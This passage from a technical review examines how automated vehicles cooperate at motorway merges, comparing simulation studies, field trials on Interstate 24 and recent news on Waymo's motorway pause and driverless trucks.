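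Studies also define collisions and failures differently. With ten AVs in each run, the same driving can be reported as a collision rate of 1% per AV or roughly 10% per run. Some studies count a vehicle that stops at the end of its lane and merges 20 seconds later as a failed merge, although it still adds to throughput.

Measuring collision rates takes far more runs than measuring other outcomes. A test needs about 30,000 collision-free merges to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one merge in 10,000 ends in a collision. Most studies simulate a few hundred to a few thousand merges, which is enough to reveal a dangerous method but not to establish that a method is safe.

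### Lane changes, gaps or both

*Z-Merge* is one of the few studies that compare a lane change with a slowdown at a ramp. Ten times a second, each AV chooses whether to move left, move right, speed up, brake, aim for a particular gap of 5 to 20 m, or carry on. A roadside unit sends each AV the queue lengths and the average speed and density of the traffic on the ramp, in the merging zone and on the 150 m of mainline before that zone.

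The study compares these AVs with AVs using three methods based on other researchers' work. In the first method, AVs make room only by changing lanes; in the second, they only adjust gaps; and in the third, they do both but use local information. The table gives results for AV shares of 5% and 60%. A merge is successful if the ramp vehicle neither collides nor stops, and the collision rate is the share of AVs that collide.

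| Method | Mean speed, 5% / 60% | Collision rate, 5% / 60% | Successful merges, 5% / 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changes only | 10.2 / 18.1 m/s | 11.3% / 2.1% | 8% / 90% |
| Gap-making only | 9.6 / 9.1 m/s | 0% / 0.07% | 16% / 59% |
| Both, local information | 9.8 / 22.4 m/s | 6.3% / 6.2% | 18% / 83% |
| Both, with roadside summaries | 10.7 / 23.3 m/s | 6.3% / 2.7% | 16% / 93% |

Gap-making was by far the safest method, but also by far the slowest when AVs made up 60% of traffic. Its queues grew as the AV share rose, while queues under the other three methods shrank. With more AVs opening gaps, more vehicles upstream had to brake, and the traffic was too dense to absorb the delay.

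However, the comparison is probably unfair to slowdowns. The researchers report that merging vehicles could not use the available gaps effectively because the gap-making method had no lane-change module. Vehicle 3 may have made room that vehicle 2 failed to take. A fairer test would give vehicle 2 the same merging policy in every run and change only what vehicles 1 and 3 may do.

The benefit of the roadside summaries is uncertain for a similar reason. *Z-Merge*, which uses them, has a merge success rate 10 percentage points higher than the method without them and less than half the collision rate, but the two methods also differ in design. Switching off the summaries in *Z-Merge* would have isolated their effect.

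Some of the collision rates are also in doubt. For the method that uses both manoeuvres with local information, the paper's text gives 21.2% at a 5% share and 4.53% at 60%, while its table gives 6.32% and 6.21%. The table is more likely to be right, because the paper's claimed reduction in collisions of "up to 57.16%" compared with that method matches the table's figures at a 60% share. If the text were correct, the reduction at a 5% share would be about 70%. The text still contains the note "We need to change this line" after a sentence about the same method, so the researchers may have updated the table without correcting the text.

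The stated demand is extreme, at 3,600 vehicles an hour in each mainline lane, or one every second, compared with one every 1.4 seconds in the running example. At the speed limit of 32 m/s, that leaves a time gap of about 0.8 seconds between vehicles before any have merged. At the gap-making method's 9.1 m/s, vehicles would be only 4 m apart, so the road can hardly have carried the full demand. Many vehicles probably waited outside the simulated section, where the measures did not include them.

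Even the best overall method is far from ready for real roads. If 2.7% of AVs collide each time they pass a ramp, a car that passes two ramps a day will crash about every 19 days. Gap-making had a much lower collision rate of 0.07%, but that is still one collision in about 1,400 passages. The AVs made decisions fast enough, taking 12 milliseconds on average when they had 100 available.

### Plans for a lane drop

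The plan-search study, from November 2026, uses better measures but a narrower kind of cooperation. On its simulated road, a ramp lane runs beside two mainline lanes and then ends. Traffic enters at 2,800 vehicles an hour, and 60% of it is AVs, which all follow a policy trained with MAPPO. At times, a plan overrides the speeds of a few AVs. It sets which lane each one must be in, its target speed, when it starts and how long it holds that speed.

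There are too many possible plans to simulate them all, so the researchers built a faster traffic model, which combines the Intelligent Driver Model with corrections learned from recorded trajectories. They used it only to shortlist promising plans, then ran each shortlisted plan 24 times in a full traffic simulator. A plan passed if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in total delay was below zero and no group's average delay rose by more than 10 seconds per vehicle. In a separate experiment, 30% of the plans selected using the model passed, compared with 2.6% of plans drawn at random.

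The researchers tested the final library of three plans on 192 new traffic patterns. They compared the library with the learned policy alone, with a library of hand-written plans, and with a simple rule under which one AV in each mainline lane holds 20 m/s for two minutes.

| Method | Total delay | Delay of the most-delayed 10% | Worst-affected lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-vehicle rule | −11.1% | −33.8 s per vehicle | +4.1 s per vehicle |
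| Hand-written plans | −10.8% | −42.4 s | +7.1 s |
| Plans found by search | −14.3% | −47.2 s | +6.2 s |

All changes are relative to the learned policy alone. The search's 14.3% saving is substantial, but the simple rule achieves more than three-quarters of it. Compared with that rule, the search reduces delay by only 3.6%. Without this comparison, the search would have looked much more valuable than it is.

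Vehicles that start in the mainline lane furthest from the ramp are the worst affected, losing an average of 6.2 seconds each even though they had no need to merge. Vehicle 1 would move into this lane in the running example. Its drivers are the easiest to overlook in a test that covers only the merge. The library passes because the researchers set the limit at 10 seconds. With a limit of 5 seconds, both libraries would have failed and only the simple rule would have passed.

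Using more cooperating vehicles did not reliably reduce delay. In a comparison of 43 candidate plans, the two-vehicle plan that the researchers kept did better than 10 of the 12 four-vehicle plans. Other two-vehicle plans made traffic worse than the learned policy did. In the plan they kept, an AV in a mainline lane aims for 18 m/s for two minutes. Starting 20 seconds later, an AV in the closing lane aims for 22 m/s for three minutes. The plan therefore slows the ramp traffic as well as the mainline. The comparison used only 24 traffic patterns, and if the researchers had selected the plan using those same patterns, the comparison somewhat overstates how well it works.

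The length of the test can reverse the result. The researchers followed one traffic pattern for 15 minutes after a plan began.

| Time since the plan began | Delay saved so far |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | −201 vehicle-seconds |
| 3 minutes | 124 |
| 5 minutes | 526 |
| 10 minutes | 8,602 |
| 15 minutes | 15,021 |

After one minute, the plan had only slowed the traffic. Its benefits came later, when traffic approaching the bottleneck flowed more freely than it would have without the plan. This run was unusually favourable, with a saving about three times the average for all 192 patterns.

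The library increased total delay in 45 of the 192 runs. Measuring only throughput would have missed some of these increases, because in 24 of those runs more vehicles crossed the bottleneck than under the learned policy. In another 16 runs, delay fell even though no more vehicles crossed.

The study gives limited evidence about decentralised merging. A central program monitors the road, selects AVs by lane and order, and assigns each its role, so the vehicles never have to decide among themselves which ones will help. The plans control only speed, so they don't address whether vehicle 1 should change lanes. The researchers also tested only one road layout, one level of demand and one AV share.

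### Signs of failure

A queue upstream of the merge is the clearest sign that cooperation has moved the delay instead of reducing it. Researchers can detect this queue only if the simulated road is long enough. A stop-and-go wave travelling upstream at 15 km/h leaves a 150 m approach after 36 seconds, but a researcher can follow it for six minutes on a 1.5 km approach.

Vehicles stopping at the end of the acceleration lane are another sign that cooperation is failing. Suppose vehicle 2 has stopped there and the mainline moves at 25 m/s. Accelerating at 2 m/s², vehicle 2 needs 12.5 seconds to reach that speed, and a mainline vehicle gains 156 m on it in that time. Unless vehicle 2 finds a very long gap, another vehicle has to brake hard. A test should therefore record where each vehicle merges as well as whether it does. If more and more merges happen in the last 50 m of the lane, helpers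 are acting too late, even if no vehicle has stopped yet.

Gains can also disappear when few vehicles are automated. In *Z-Merge*, 93% of merges succeed when AVs make up 60% of vehicles, but the success rate falls to 51% when they make up 20% and to 25% when they make up 10%. At 5%, the AVs with roadside summaries do no better than those that only make gaps. A method that works only when more than 40% of vehicles are automated could not help the first AVs on the road.

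Simulated human drivers who yield too readily make a merging AV look more capable than it is. A simple check is to repeat the test with drivers who never make room. If vehicle 2 then crashes, its policy has learned to rely on others making room. In the original test, the simulated drivers should also rarely change lanes for vehicle 2, since only about 3% of the recorded drivers in vehicle 3's position did so.

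If simulated human drivers yield too little, cooperation looks more useful than it is, because there are more failed merges for it to prevent. In *Z-Merge*, at a 5% AV share, more than four in five ramp vehicles stop or crash whatever method the AVs use. Such a simulation may exaggerate how much AVs can help at higher shares. Before adding any AVs, researchers should check that simulated traffic with only human drivers reproduces the speeds, gaps and merging positions recorded at a real ramp.

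### Real vehicles in virtual traffic

Many field tests of cooperative driving run a few real vehicles on an empty track and send them data about virtual neighbours, so a mistake damages nothing. In *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2026), two or three real AVs took part in scenes of 5 to 12 vehicles at intersections and roundabouts, and virtual vehicles stood in for most of the human-driven ones. Such a test includes real engines, brakes and radio delays, but the virtual drivers behave as the researchers programmed them to.

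Even a small test can reveal a problem that a simulation missed. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a trial of a cooperative method with three real and three virtual vehicles. One real car slowed down more gently than it had in simulation, for passenger comfort, which triggered another car's emergency response. The same could happen at a ramp. If vehicle 2's plan assumes that vehicle 3 will brake at 2 m/s², but vehicle 3 brakes at only 1 m/s², the gap will be 4 m shorter than planned in less than three seconds.

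*A Decentralized Time- and Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2019) reports an earlier trial at Mcity, a test track in Michigan. An automated Audi A3 drove a route with an on-ramp, a speed reduction zone and a roundabout. A human driver in the same model took 218 seconds to complete the route. The automated car took 17% less time and was 21% more fuel-efficient on the ramp. These results cover only the automated car, not the traffic around it.

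Tests of negotiated merging with real vehicles are just as small, like the proving-ground trial with two cars that exchanged radio messages.

### A trial in real motorway traffic

The largest trial of using AVs to control traffic took place on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, from 14 to 18 November 2022, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. A group of universities put 100 specially equipped cars into ordinary traffic to reduce stop-and-go waves.

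The control system had two layers, as *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* explains. A central planner collected traffic data and sent target speeds to the cars over the mobile phone network. A controller in each car then set the car's speed using the sensors of its ordinary adaptive cruise control. Some of these controllers followed fixed rules, and others were trained with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the reinforcement learning work from simulation to deployment.

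One of the fixed-rule controllers has a clear result. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, used it in a single car during one morning rush hour, on about 9 km of a motorway with four lanes in that direction. At every moment the controller computes three accelerations and applies the lowest:

$$a = \min(a_{\text{safe}},\ a_{\text{target}},\ a_{\text{anticipate}})$$

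The first keeps the car slow enough to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. The second steers the car towards a target speed. If the planner supplies no target, the car uses the average speed of the vehicle ahead over about the length of one wave, plus a small correction to keep it from falling too far behind. When the vehicle ahead alternates between 5 and 15 m/s, the car drives at a fairly steady 10 m/s. The third responds to changes in the speed of the vehicle ahead as gently as safety allows.

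Speed variance was 50% lower over the 1.4 km behind the car than in front of it, so typical swings were about 30% smaller, for example 3.5 m/s either side of the average instead of 5. The effect was strongest over the first 200 to 400 m, and the waves reappeared about 600 m back. If vehicles in slow traffic are 20 m apart, front to front, one AV smooths the driving of about 30 others, and AVs making up about 3% of traffic could cover a whole lane.

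If vehicle 3 slows down and starts such a wave, an AV several vehicles behind could weaken it without any information about vehicle 2. The effect also appeared in traffic where only 1 to 3% of vehicles were automated, which is encouraging because cooperative merging usually achieves little at that level.

But the evidence is limited to one car in one hour, and the traffic behind that car may have been smoother partly for other reasons. The car did not change lanes or make room for other vehicles. Its safety guarantee applies only if no other vehicle makes an unsafe lane change in front of it, which is the main danger at a ramp. The front sensor also lost the vehicle ahead several times during the experiment, which can happen on curves and slopes. A controller that treats this as an empty road can greatly overestimate its gap.

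A trial of cooperative merging could use the same measuring equipment. The cameras described in *I-24 MOTION* (2023) record the path of every vehicle on the instrumented stretch, whether or not it has a radio, so researchers could measure the delay to human drivers far behind the merge. The paper lists similar open-road sites in Osaka and in Braunschweig, Germany. Researchers could switch cooperation on and off at random over many rush hours to separate its effect from ordinary changes in traffic.

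### Driverless vehicles on motorways

Companies already run driverless vehicles on public motorways, although their robotaxis recently had to stop using them. Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, opened motorway rides to the public in November 2025. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that Waymo offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas.

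California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways, effective 11 November 2026, for repeatedly entering work zones, not for problems with merging. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that three of the cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo had already suspended motorway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled the software of 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July.

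Waymo said the incidents on US 101 caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). To have the ban lifted, the company must show that its cars detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. It has also paused motorway rides in its other markets, and they had not resumed by 30 November, when Planetizen published *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026). Tests with trained specialists on board continue, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

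The incidents involved situations that a helper also has to recognise, although the ban itself is not evidence for or against cooperative merging. A work zone can close the lane that vehicle 1 is merging into. When police hold back traffic, other vehicles should not move into the empty road ahead of the police. The merging simulations described above include neither situation.

*The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that trucks from the developer Aurora had driven 440,000 miles (about 700,000 km) autonomously by June 2026. *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (Mogg, 2026) reports that some of the automated trucks in Texas have no backup driver. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that California issued its first permits for testing automated trucks in August, to Aurora and Kodiak. Distance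 driven is a poor measure of merging ability, because a truck can cover hundreds of kilometres between ramps. It would be better to record how often a truck met a merging vehicle, whether it slowed down or moved over, and how much that delayed the traffic behind it.
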